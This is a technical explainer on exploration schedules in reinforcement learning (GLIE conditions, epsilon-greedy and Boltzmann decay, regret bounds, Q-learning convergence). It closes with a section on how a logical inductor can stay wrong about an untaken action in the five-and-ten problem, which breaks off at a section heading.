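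The 1/n² schedule keeps ε positive after every visit and makes it tend to zero, which some teaching material treats as sufficient. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a thesis, epsilon-greedy exploration satisfies the GLIE conditions when ε is annealed (gradually lowered) to zero. The 1/n² schedule is a counterexample, because the agent can become greedy in the limit without trying every action infinitely often.

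The sum of 1/nᵃ is infinite if a is at most 1 and finite if a is larger, so 1/n is the fastest safe schedule among the powers of n. No safe schedule is the fastest overall. Exploring with probability 1/(n · ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, still gives an infinite sum, although the total from the second visit to the millionth is only about 3.4. Dividing each probability in a safe schedule by the sum of the probabilities so far gives another safe schedule that decays faster. The sum test is enough to determine how sparse exploration can be for a table of Q-values, but for a logical inductor it also matters which sparse sets of rounds its traders can pick out.

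### Schedules for epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration

Singh and colleagues use the boundary at 1/n to construct two GLIE policies. In both, n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited the current state s.

The first is epsilon-greedy with ε = c/n(s), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If exploration picks uniformly from m actions, each action has a probability of at least c/(m · n(s)). These probabilities add up to infinity, so every action passes the test. The agent therefore visits every state infinitely often, so n(s) goes to infinity and ε goes to zero in each state. With two actions and c = 0.5, an action that always has the lower estimate gets about 3.6 trials in a million visits.

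The second policy uses Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, which weights each action a in state s by e^(β · Q(s, a)), where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choice concentrates on the greedy action. β must go to infinity for the policy to become greedy in the limit, so the question is how fast it may grow.

Let C(s) be the largest gap in state s between the highest estimate and any other. To find the probability of an action, one divides its weight by the sum of all m weights, and this sum is at most m times the largest weight. Every action therefore has a probability of at least

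(1/m) · e^(−β · C(s))

If β is at most ln n(s)/C(s), the exponential is at least 1/n(s), and every action has a probability of at least 1/(m · n(s)), so the sum is again infinite. Setting β equal to ln n(s)/C(s) also makes β go to infinity, because bounded rewards keep the estimates, and therefore C(s), bounded.

For estimates of 5 and 3, the gap is 2. At the 1,000th visit, β is ln 1000/2, or about 3.45, and the agent takes the lower-rated action with probability 1/1001. At the millionth visit, β has doubled to about 6.91, and the probability is about one in a million. An agent that used twice this β throughout would take the lower-rated action with probability about 1/n² at the nth visit and might never try it again.

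If a third action has an estimate of 4, its gap is half the largest gap, and its probability falls only as 1/√n. At the millionth visit, the agent still takes it about once in 1,000 times, which is about a thousand times as often as it takes the action with estimate 3.

### One clock for all states

Making exploration depend only on the total number of steps t is simpler, but such a schedule can fail when there is more than one state. The thesis gives ε proportional to 1/t as a common choice. Chi's lecture slides, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), list epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/k as GLIE, where k is a single index for the whole sequence of policies. This is correct for the two buttons, because there is only one state and every step visits it.

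*Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, 2021) gives an example with S states in a row. Moving right takes the agent one state further, and moving left returns it to the first state. Moving left in the first state gives a reward of 0.01. Moving right in the last state leaves the agent where it is, and the reward is 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor is close to 1, the best policy is always to move right. An agent that has rarely or never seen the large reward can underestimate the value of the last state, and from then on it moves right only when it explores.

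Suppose that such an agent moves right with probability 1/t at step t. It can be in the third state only if its last two moves were both to the right. If it is in the first state at step 1,000, the expected number of visits it will ever make to the third state from then on is at most

1/(1000 · 1001) + 1/(1001 · 1002) + … = 1/1000

Each term in the sum is a difference, such as 1/1000 − 1/1001, so everything cancels except the initial 1/1000. The agent therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever seeing the third state again, even though it will move right infinitely many times.

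More generally, suppose reaching a state takes L exploratory moves in a row and the agent explores with probability 1/tᵃ at step t. The chance of L such moves starting around step t is about 1/t^(aL), and the sum of these chances is infinite only if aL is at most 1. An exploration rate that depends only on the total step count must therefore decay no faster than t^(−1/L). In the row of S states, L is S − 1 for the last state, and Al Marjani and colleagues prove that for any a above 1/(S − 1), the agent has a positive probability of visiting the last state only finitely often.

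They also prove that a slightly slower decay is enough in every communicating process. Let M be the number of steps on the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. If ε is at least t^(−1/(M+1)), the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The 1 added to M accounts for the action the agent must try once it arrives.

The proof needs a state-action pair that the agent tries often enough. With S states and A actions, at least one pair has been tried k times by step S · A · k, because otherwise the trials would add up to fewer than the number of steps. From there, the agent follows the right route by exploration alone with probability at least a constant times 1/k, and these probabilities sum to infinity. An agent that does not know M can use its largest possible value, S − 1, which gives ε = t^(−1/S).

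Such schedules decay very slowly. For L = 10, the fastest permitted power is t^(−1/10), so after a million steps the agent still explores 25% of the time. The rate falls to 1% only at step 10²⁰. Faster decay is safe in ergodic processes, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Al Marjani and colleagues show that any decay exponent below 1 works in this case, because the number of visits to each state grows in proportion to t.

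Boltzmann exploration needs a similar correction if all states share one β. Projective simulation is a learning model in which an agent strengthens connections between situations and actions. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) considers such an agent in tasks that consist of separate episodes, and the agent changes β only when an episode ends. In the worst case, the agent has to take one particular action in each of N non-terminal states, one after another, to try a given pair. If no estimate is larger than B in absolute value, each of these actions has a probability of at least e^(−2Bβ)/m, and the whole sequence has a probability of at least a constant times e^(−2NBβ). This is at least a constant times 1/k in episode k if β is at most

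ln k/(2NB)

Dividing the logarithm by N has the same effect as taking the N-th root of the exploration probability, which is also how the exponent −1/L arises.

### A separate count for each state

If the exploration probability decays on a global clock, it falls in a distant state while the agent is elsewhere, so the agent may arrive there with almost no chance of exploring further. Counting visits separately for each state removes this problem, because the probability then falls only when the agent visits that state. A university tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning 3* (2019), recommends a different ε for each state as "more practical". For schedules as fast as 1/n, the proof of infinite exploration also depends on the separate counts.

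The visits can still be extremely rare. For example, an agent in a row of four states might move right with probability 1/n at its n-th visit to the current state and otherwise move left. After a million visits to the first state, it has moved right from there about 14.4 times on average, giving about 14 visits to the second state. From there, it has moved right about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.3 times, giving about 3 visits to the third.

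Visits to the second state grow like log t, visits to the third like log log t, and so on along the row. Squaring the number of visits to the first state, from a million to a trillion, raises visits to the second and third states to only about 28 and 4. Ten visits to the third state require about 12,400 visits to the second, which in turn require a number of visits to the first that has more than 5,000 digits.

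The table below compares three schedules for this row of four states. All figures are expected numbers for an agent whose greedy action is always to move left.

| Probability of moving right | Moves right in the first million steps | Visits to the third state in the first million steps | Visits to the third state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t, on a global clock | 14 | 0.75 | at most about 0.000001 |
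| 1/√t, on a global clock | 2,000 | 12 | infinitely many |
| 1/n(s), with a count for each state | about 20 | 3 | infinitely many |

The global clock with 1/√t gives four times as many visits to the third state as the separate counts, but it takes about a hundred times as many exploratory moves, each of which may reduce reward. The global clock also works only because the designer knew that the third state was two moves away. The separate counts work without that knowledge and guarantee infinitely many visits to every state in a row of any finite length.

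An experiment in *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this guarantee can be of little help in practice. The agent had to learn the best policy in chains of five states similar to the row above. At each step it chose at random with probability 1/n(s) or 0.001, whichever was larger. These random choices ensured infinitely many visits to every pair, but the agent learned too slowly to be useful. The rest of the time, it explored according to its current estimate of the decision process and neglected other processes that could have produced the same data. The paper proposes keeping several sets of estimates, each trained on a different random part of the data, and acting at each step on a random sample from their range.

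An agent can also explore for many steps in a row without deciding at random before each step whether to explore. The algorithm in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this decision once per episode. In episode t, it follows an exploratory policy for the whole episode with probability 1/tᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. In the row of states, an agent that moved right throughout each exploratory episode would reach a state L moves away with probability 1/tᵃ instead of 1/t^(aL), so the permitted exponent would no longer depend on the distance.

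## What vanishing exploration costs in learning time and reward

A schedule that passes the divergent-sum test lets an agent eventually correct every misleading estimate, but this may take longer than the agent will run, and the agent loses reward in the meantime. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the total reward lost up to a given time compared with always acting optimally. For the two-button agent, each press of B instead of A adds 0.3 to the regret.

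An agent that stays stuck on B has a regret of 0.3N after N rounds, so its regret grows linearly. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round goes to zero, but sublinear rates can differ widely. At a million rounds, N^0.9 is about 251,000 and ln N is about 14. Part of the loss comes from exploring when the greedy action is already best, and the rest comes from acting on wrong estimates. A schedule that fades faster loses less reward to exploration but leaves wrong estimates in place for longer.

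### How often an agent must try a worse action

The two buttons form a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which each action gives random rewards with a fixed average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call bandits the most basic sequential decision problems with an exploration-exploitation trade-off. An action's gap is how far its average reward falls below that of the best action. Because actions don't affect later rounds, the expected regret from a worse action is its gap multiplied by the expected number of times the agent takes it.

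Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that even a very good learner has to keep trying the worse actions. Their theorem covers agents whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of n, in every bandit of a given type. Such an agent must take each worse action at least about

ln n / D

times in n rounds, on average. D measures how easily one can tell the rewards of the worse action from those of the best action. If the worse action pays 1 with probability p and the best action pays 1 with probability q, then

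D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose that button B gives a reward of 1 on half of its presses, instead of always giving 0.5. Then D is about 0.223, and the agent must press B about 62 times in a million rounds, losing about 19 in reward. If B gives 1 on 77% of its presses, D falls to about 0.0027, and the agent must press B about 5,100 times, losing about 153. For small gaps, D is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. An action nearly as good as the best one therefore needs many more trials, and the agent loses more reward in total even though it loses less per trial.

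The bound holds because the agent must also do well if B is the better button. In an alternative problem where B gives a reward slightly more than 80% of the time, the results of k presses of B are typically about e^(Dk) times less likely than in the real problem. If k is only half of (ln n)/D, this factor is √n, so in the alternative the agent would see equally discouraging results with a probability of about 1/√n. It would then neglect the better button for most of the n rounds, so its expected regret would be of order n/√n = √n. This is a positive power of n, which the theorem's condition rules out.

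A related bound limits how quickly an agent can identify a good action, regardless of the rewards it earns along the way. Even-Dar and colleagues showed in 2002 that, with m actions, on the order of (m/ξ²) · ln(1/δ) trials are enough to find an action within ξ of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proved a matching lower bound for every way of choosing the trials. Halving ξ therefore quadruples the number of trials needed.

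### Schedules with and without a known gap

Epsilon-greedy can match the logarithmic growth in the Lai-Robbins bound if the designer knows something about the gaps. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study the schedule

εₙ = min(1, c · m/(d² · n))

for rewards between 0 and 1, where m is the number of actions, d is a lower bound on the smallest gap, and c is a constant. If c is above 5, the probability of taking a worse action in round n is at most of order 1/n, so regret grows logarithmically.

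This schedule decays as 1/n, like the fastest safe power of n in the previous section, but its multiplier is much larger. By round n, the agent has tried each action at random about (c/d²) · ln n times. It misjudges two actions only if at least one of their averages is off by d/2 or more. After k trials, the probability of such an error in a given direction is at most e^(−kd²/2), which here is n^(−c/2). For c above 2, the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, so misjudgements add only a constant to the regret. The theorem requires a larger c because the number of random trials also fluctuates.

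With c = 6 and d = 0.3, the agent with the two buttons explores in each of the first 133 rounds and about 1,300 times in a million rounds. It presses B in about half of these explorations, losing about 200 in total reward. If the designer knows only that the gap is at least 0.03, the agent explores about 71,000 times and the loss rises to about 10,600. If the designer sets d too high, the agent explores less than the theorem requires, and the logarithmic bound no longer applies.

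Choosing exploratory actions less blindly removes the need to know the gap. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, describes a rule by Agrawal that tries each action once and then always takes the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 · ln t / number of trials so far)

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent tries the action and slowly grows when it does not, so the agent returns to every action. If the first press of A fails, the agent presses B in rounds 3 and 4 and goes back to A in round 5. Auer and colleagues proved that this rule's regret is at most (8m/Δ) · ln n + 5m, where Δ is the smallest gap. For the two buttons, this bound is about 750 over a million rounds. Methods that add such a bonus are called optimistic because they treat an uncertain action as if it were as good as it might plausibly be.

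An epsilon-greedy agent that doesn't know the gap has to balance the reward it loses by exploring against the reward it loses through poor estimates. Suppose it explores with probability t^(−a) in round t. Over N rounds, it then loses reward of order N^(1−a) by exploring. By round t, it has tried each action at random on the order of t^(1−a) times, so its estimates are typically off by about t^(−(1−a)/2). In the worst case, it loses about that much per round by preferring the wrong action, or about N^((1+a)/2) in total. The two losses grow at the same rate when a = 1/3, where both are of order N^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

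For optimistic methods, worst-case regret is of order √N, which is the best possible. If two actions differ by only 0.001 in average reward, telling them apart takes on the order of a million trials, so an agent may lose about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 in reward before it can tell which is better. This is compatible with logarithmic regret, because the logarithmic bound assumes that the gap stays fixed as N grows, while the √N bound allows the worst gap for each N.

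Rawson and Balan (2022), in *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning*, study a harder setting, in which a random state appears in each round, unaffected by earlier actions, and neural networks predict the reward of each action in that state. With ε = t^(−p), their bound on the loss in round t combines a term of order t^(−p) with one of order t^(−(1−p)/2), so the best choice is again p = 1/3. For ε = 1/t, the bound falls only as √(ln ln t/ln t). Leaving out constants, it is about 0.44 at round one million, compared with 0.01 for ε = t^(−1/3). Logarithmic regret does not follow because Rawson and Balan assume only that the networks' average squared error falls as √(ln n/n) after n trials, which allows many more misjudgements than a running average would make.

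One experiment tested the method on images of handwritten digits. In each round the agent chose one of five images and received its digit as the reward. With a network of three convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) and one further layer, the agent approached the best possible reward, and in a single run its loss fell roughly as t^(−1/2). A network with only one hidden layer did not reach that level, and two linear methods did no better than random choice. However much data exploration supplies, an agent can't learn values that its model is unable to represent.

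### The difficulty with Boltzmann exploration

Boltzmann exploration tries clearly bad actions less often than epsilon-greedy does. However, *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) showed that no schedule in which the inverse temperature β only rises is close to optimal for all bandits.

The original two buttons, with B always giving 0.5, illustrate the conflict. An agent with accurate estimates presses B with probability about e^(−0.3β). For logarithmic regret, that probability has to fall as 1/n, so β must be about ln n/0.3. But if the first press of A fails, the estimates are 0 and 0.5, and the agent presses A with probability about e^(−0.5β), which is n^(−5/3) under this schedule. These probabilities have a finite sum, and the agent has about a 45% chance of never pressing A again. Since the first press fails 20% of the time, about 9% of agents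 using this schedule lose 0.3 per round forever, which makes the expected regret linear.

A slower schedule, with β = 2 · ln n, fixes this. An agent with the unlucky estimates now presses A with a probability of about 1/n, so it will recover eventually. But an agent with accurate estimates presses B with a probability of about n^(−0.6), which means more than 600 presses in a million rounds, and the number grows as N^0.4. Under this schedule, the probability of exploring depends on the size of the estimated gap but not on the evidence behind it, so an estimate of 0 has the same effect after one trial as after a thousand. The 2017 paper corrects this by making the randomness for each action depend on how often the agent has tried it. For a fixed gap, regret is then of order ln² N, and the agent doesn't need to know the gap.

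### How rare actions slow Q-learning

With many states, each estimate also depends on estimates for later states, so an error in the estimate for a rarely tried action can slow the convergence of others. Suppose a Q-learning agent without noise updates every state-action pair equally often, and all its estimates have the same error. With a step size of 1/n, the n-th update multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n, so the error after n updates is of order n^(−(1−γ)). For γ = 0.9, this is n^(−0.1), so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates.

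Szepesvari extended this kind of calculation to unequal frequencies in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-Learning* (1997). Let R be the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by the frequency of the most common. For γ above 1/2 and step sizes of 1/n, the error is of order t^(−R(1−γ)). If γ = 0.9 and the rarest pair occurs a tenth as often as the most common, the exponent is only 0.01, and halving the error under this bound takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many steps. The result requires the rarest pair to keep a positive frequency. As exploration fades, R and the exponent both go to zero.

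Most finite-time bounds for Q-learning assume that the agent follows one fixed policy. Those that let the policy change with the estimates have usually assumed that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed positive frequency. Nanda and Chen point out that this assumes away the problem of exploration. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for staying in the first state and 0 for moving to a second, from which it always returns. If it leaves the first state with probability p, it spends a share p/(1 + p) of its time in the second, which goes to zero as p does.

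Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy exists under which the agent can get from every state to every other. The agent never has to follow this policy. It picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise uses Boltzmann choice, with ε, the temperature and the step size α all constant. The bound on the average squared error after k steps has the form

(starting error) · (1 − α · c₁)^k + (noise of order α)

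where c₁ depends on ε and on the environment. The starting error fades exponentially, but a constant step size leaves some noise behind. To reach an average error of ξ, the designer can make α proportional to ξ² and run the agent for a number of steps of order 1/α. The number of steps is therefore of order 1/ξ², up to logarithmic factors, which is the same order as for an agent that acts at random throughout.

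The constants hidden in this order are very large. One of them is (m/ε)^(4r+2), where m is the number of actions and r is roughly the number of moves needed to get between the two states farthest apart. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 64 when r = 1 and by about 16,000 when r = 3. If ε went to zero, this factor would grow without limit.

The experiments used a ring of 20 states with ten actions. Nine actions left the agent where it was and gave no reward, while the tenth moved it to the next state and gave a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the true values are 100 for moving and 99 for staying, but the agent started with misleading estimates of 90 for moving and 100 for staying. With ε = 0.1, it therefore moved on only about 1% of steps at first, and a full lap would have taken about 2,000 steps at that rate. Its estimates converged, but more slowly and with more variation between runs than those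 of an agent choosing at random. In this ring r is 19, so the factor (m/ε)^(4r+2) is 100⁷⁸, or 10¹⁵⁶, and the bound can therefore be very far from actual learning times.

Nanda and Chen also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1. Smaller values slowed learning but brought the agent's final behaviour closer to optimal. Their proof does not cover exact epsilon-greedy, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, because the proof requires choice probabilities that change smoothly with the estimates. In the experiment, exact epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 still converged, whereas a fully greedy agent did not. They leave a finite-time analysis of the exact rule to future work.

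### Regret when exploration fades in many states

In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let exploration go to zero and prove what they describe as the first sublinear regret bound for Q-learning with its standard update rule. (This is Rahul Singh, not the Singh of the SARSA theorem.) To measure regret, they take the difference at each step between the best value achievable from the agent's current state and the value the agent will obtain, then multiply it by 1 − γ to put it on the scale of a single reward. This measure is lenient because it compares an agent in a bad state with the best policy from that state, not with an agent that would have avoided it.

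Fading exploration causes two difficulties for a finite-time proof. The first concerns mixing time, the number of steps after which the agent's current state and action no longer depend noticeably on where it started. Averages over a run become reliable only after many mixing times. If the agent takes some action with probability 1/1000, it waits about 1,000 visits to try it once, and the wait grows without bound as the probability goes to zero.

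The other difficulty is that the contraction weakens. Each step updates one pair and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. If a pair accounts for a share μ of all steps, an average step keeps a share 1 − μ of its error and reduces the remaining share by the factor γ:

(1 − μ) + μ · γ = 1 − (1 − γ) · μ

With γ = 0.9, this is 0.999 when μ is 1% and 0.99999 when μ is 0.01%. The proof that SARSA converges under a GLIE policy could ignore this effect because it only required each pair's own step sizes to have an infinite sum. A bound on learning time has to count every step between a pair's updates.

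Suppose exploration fades as n^(−a), so the contraction weakens at the same rate, and the step size is n^(−(1−b)). The error at step n then shrinks by a fraction of order n^(−(1−b)) · n^(−a). The starting error disappears only if these fractions sum to infinity, which requires b to be at least a. Fading exploration therefore requires step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/n, so they average out less of the noise.

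With b = a, the main terms in the regret bound are N^(1−a), from exploration, and N^(1/2+4a), from wrong estimates. Raising a lowers the first exponent and raises the second, and they are equal at a = 1/10, where both are 9/10. In the bandit calculation, the exponent for wrong estimates was only 1/2 + a/2, so exploration could fade as quickly as t^(−1/3), compared with only about n^(−0.1) here.

The bound approaches N^(9/10) without reaching it. Singh, Chandak and colleagues replace the greedy choice with a Boltzmann choice, for the same reason as Nanda and Chen, and letting it sharpen over time adds a small amount to the exponent. Fading exploration also makes the estimates converge more slowly. If the agent always acts at random, the bound on their error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. With a close to 1/10, the bound falls only as about n^(−0.15),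 and halving it takes about 100 times as many steps.

The table compares how fast regret grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the number of rounds it takes for the average loss per round to fall to 0.01.

| Order of regret | Where it applies | Value at one million rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(9/10) | Q-learning with fading exploration | 251,000 | 10²⁰ |
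| N^(2/3) | Epsilon-greedy in a bandit, gap unknown | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| √N | Optimistic methods, worst-case gap | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ln N | Good bandit methods, fixed gap | 14 | about 650 |

The constants make the bound in the first row even less useful. It contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 for γ = 0.9. Regret can't exceed N when rewards are between 0 and 1, and 1,000 · N^(9/10) is below N only when N is above 10³⁰. The bound therefore shows that the average loss goes to zero, but it doesn't narrow the possible regret in any run that could take place. Its other constants depend on the environment, because no bound of this kind can hold for every environment at once.

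The proof also assumes that every state keeps a positive visit frequency, however greedy the agent becomes. This excludes the row of states from the previous section, where visits to distant states depend on exploration. Nanda and Chen's assumption allows such environments, but they state their bound for constant exploration. Neither result gives a learning time for the row when exploration fades.

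For pure Boltzmann exploration, Singh, Chandak and colleagues run into the same conflict as in bandits. They set β to a constant times ln n, and the constant must be small enough to keep the agent exploring even when the estimates differ as much as possible. With discounting, estimates can be as large as the highest reward divided by 1 − γ, so the permitted constant is tiny. Let x be the smallest gap between an optimal and an inferior action, multiplied by (1 − γ) and divided by the highest reward. Even if the designer knows the gap, the best exponent in the bound is

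(16 + x)/(16 + 2x)

For γ = 0.9, a highest reward of 1 and a gap of 1, this exponent is about 0.994. At a million steps, N^0.994 is about 92% of N.

Optimistic versions of Q-learning achieve regret of order √N in the same kind of problem, which means that much of the regret comes from exploring at random. Singh, Chandak and colleagues leave open whether standard Q-learning could match the N^(2/3) regret of epsilon-greedy bandits or whether having many states makes this impossible. N^(9/10) is an upper bound, and the true regret may be much lower.

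### Smooth policies and greedy policies

All of these Q-learning bounds assume that values are stored in a lookup table. Geoffrey Gordon showed in the 1990s that when SARSA instead estimates values with a weighted sum of features, the weights can oscillate without converging under an epsilon-greedy policy. His paper *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) proves that the weights nevertheless stay bounded.

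Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup got convergence to a single point by changing the policy. In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (2002), the agent uses SARSA updates to evaluate its current policy, then derives a new policy from the estimates. They proved that this process converges to a unique solution from any starting policy if every action keeps at least some fixed probability and the policy is Lipschitz continuous in the estimates with a small enough constant. A policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if changing the estimates by some amount changes the choice probabilities by at most L times that amount.

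An epsilon-greedy policy has no such constant, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch which action is greedy. Boltzmann choice between two actions has the constant β/4, because when the estimates are nearly equal, a small change in the difference between them changes each probability by β/4 times as much. But the policy becomes greedy only if β goes to infinity, which makes β/4 go to infinity too. A theorem that requires a fixed small constant therefore excludes every Boltzmann policy that becomes greedy in the limit.

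Later results have kept the requirement. Kim and Laber (2026), in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA*, report that Melo and colleagues proved convergence to a unique point for policies with a small constant, and that Zou and colleagues later added finite-time error bounds. These bounds also apply to lookup tables, since a table is a weighted sum with one feature for each state-action pair. Nanda and Chen observe that the bounds don't guarantee convergence to Q\*, because SARSA reaches Q\* only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy. For tabular SARSA, the GLIE theorem therefore guarantees convergence to the optimal values but doesn't say how fast, while the finite-time bounds give a rate for policies that stay too smooth to be optimal.

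Kim and Laber address a different weakness, which is sensitivity to the step size. In their tests of standard Q-learning and SARSA on two small benchmark tasks, performance dropped sharply once the step size passed about 1.0 on one task and 0.8 on the other, while small steps made learning slow. Their implicit updates use the new weights on both sides of the update equation. In the simplest case, with a single weight w and a target T, the new weight w′ satisfies w′ = w + α · (T − w′), which gives

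w′ = w + (α/(1 + α)) · (T − w)

Even with α = 10, the weight moves only 91% of the way to the target, so it can't overshoot. Kim and Laber's finite-time bounds for SARSA allow a much wider range of step sizes, but they still assume a Lipschitz policy, which conflicts with greediness. Kim and Laber also mention a recent result for Q-learning with weighted features. It lets the temperature adapt to the weights but, like Gordon's theorem, guarantees only that the weights end up in a bounded set.

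Deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, are even further from meeting the conditions of these theorems. Designers usually choose exploration schedules for these networks by experiment. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (Perkins, Escobar and Green, 2025) compares several schedules on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each time step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or the episode reaches its limit of 500 steps.

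With exponential decay, ε = β^t, the best β tested was 0.9999. Larger values kept the agent acting at random for too long, and smaller ones left it stuck with a poor policy. An inverse schedule earned the highest average reward, nearly 300 per episode. Exponential decay multiplied by a sine wave earned less, but more than a logarithmic schedule or a linear one that reached zero after 25,000 iterations.

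The ranking changed when Perkins and colleagues changed how the agent learned from past steps. Deep Q-networks commonly store these steps and learn from random samples of them. Prioritized replay more often picks the steps where the agent's estimates were most wrong. With prioritized replay, the linear, logarithmic and sine-wave schedules each earned about 100 more reward per episode, while the inverse schedule did very badly. Results also differed substantially from run to run, so the experiment can't establish which schedule is best even for CartPole.

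The best exponential schedule (β = 0.9999) fails the divergent-sum test because its exploration probabilities add up to about 10,000. An agent that runs forever on this schedule is therefore certain to stop exploring at some point. The linear schedule stops exploring entirely after an expected 12,500 exploratory steps. In a training run of limited length, an agent can learn a good policy before its exploration runs out, depending on the task and the rest of the training method.

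## How a logical inductor can stay wrong about an action it never takes

Like a reinforcement learner's estimates, a logical inductor's prices can forever undervalue an action the agent never takes, even though traders can keep trading every day. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows this with a formal version of the earlier choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note.

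### The five-and-ten problem

On round n, the agent takes an amount Aₙ, which is either 5 or 10, and its utility is

Uₙ = Aₙ/10

The five is therefore worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent is a program that compares two conditional expected utilities, using the inductor's prices for that day:

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10)

Aₙ = 10 otherwise

The agent takes the ten even if the two values are equal. Garrabrant nevertheless argued that for some logical inductors it ends up taking the five on every round, which would rule out a proof that it always ends up taking the ten.

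Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it reasons about, which means it can come to know its own choice. If it is certain that it will take the five, the probability of taking the ten is 0, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. By convention, logical inductors set the conditional price to 1 when the condition has a price of 0. The ten would then appear to have a utility of 1, and the agent would take it. The agent therefore keeps taking the five only if the price of "the agent takes the ten" stays above zero and the conditional prices undervalue the ten.

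### A bet that counts only if the agent takes the ten

Traders influence conditional prices through the conditional bets described earlier, also called conditional contracts. Suppose that "the agent takes the ten" has a price of 0.10 and "the agent takes the ten and U > 1/2" has a price of 0.02. The price of "U > 1/2" conditional on taking the ten is then 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. To bet against a high utility, a trader sells one share of the second sentence and buys 0.2 shares of the first.

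| Trade | Cash now | Value if the agent takes the five | Value if it takes the ten and U > 1/2 | Value if it takes the ten and U ≤ 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 1 share of "takes the ten and U > 1/2" at 0.02 | +0.02 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Buy 0.2 shares of "takes the ten" at 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The buyer's gains and losses are the seller's with the signs reversed, so the buyer risks 0.2 to gain 0.8. A trader can bet on the utility itself by buying or selling 1/n of such a contract for each of the n thresholds in the formula for expected value. If the conditional expected utility is 0.2 and the ten turns out to be worth 1, the seller of this combined contract again loses 0.8.

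Garrabrant and colleagues use this construction to prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces another logical inductor, one that takes the sentence as an extra axiom. The theorem holds trivially, and doesn't guarantee sensible conditional prices, if the sentence contradicts what the deductive process will settle. No possible worlds then remain in which a trader could make money, so any prices satisfy the criterion. This happens with the sentence "the agent takes the ten" if the agent takes the five.

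### One trader with most of the money

Garrabrant's bad inductor is a variant of the algorithm used to prove that logical inductors exist. The original algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders and gives each a share of a combined portfolio, with smaller shares for those further down the list. It also limits each trader's losses, and the limits total 2 dollars. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trade can't gain more than a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These amounts total less than 1 dollar over all days. At such prices, the traders' orders nearly cancel out.

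The variant adds a dominant trader with far more money than the others, say 100 dollars. This trader uses conditional contracts to hold the expected utility of the five near 0.5, which is correct, and that of the ten near 0, which is wrong. Any value clearly below 0.5 would mislead the agent, so suppose the trader holds the ten at about 0.2. It sells no contracts at 0.2 but will stake all its money selling them at 0.21. The price can rise past 0.21 only if other traders want to buy more than this trader can sell.

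The other traders can't afford to push the price above 0.2. As long as the dominant trader loses nothing, they have at most about 3 dollars in total, made up of their original 2 and the 1 that the algorithm may let them gain. That buys at most 15 contracts at 0.2 each, and selling those contracts puts only 12 of the dominant trader's dollars at risk. Holding the ten's price at 0.01 would put about 297 dollars at risk, so a trader needs more money to make the ten look worse.

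The dominant trader also has to keep the price of "the agent takes the ten" above zero, which it can do by buying shares at a price of 1/n² on round n. With 3 dollars, the other traders can sell it only about three shares per round, so its purchases cost less than 5 dollars over all rounds.

In each round, the agent now finds an expected utility of 0.5 for the five and 0.2 for the ten, so it takes the five. The dominant trader loses nothing on its contracts about the five, which were accurately priced, and its contracts about the ten are void. It still has almost as much money as before, and it places the same bets in the next round.

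This assumes that the deductive process settles the agent's choice and its utility before the next round begins. Until then, the possibility that the agent took the ten still counts against the trader's budget. At 12 dollars per round, 100 dollars would cover only eight unsettled rounds. If results arrive late, the trader can bet in rounds that are further apart, and the agent takes the five in those rounds.

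### Why the bad prices satisfy the criterion

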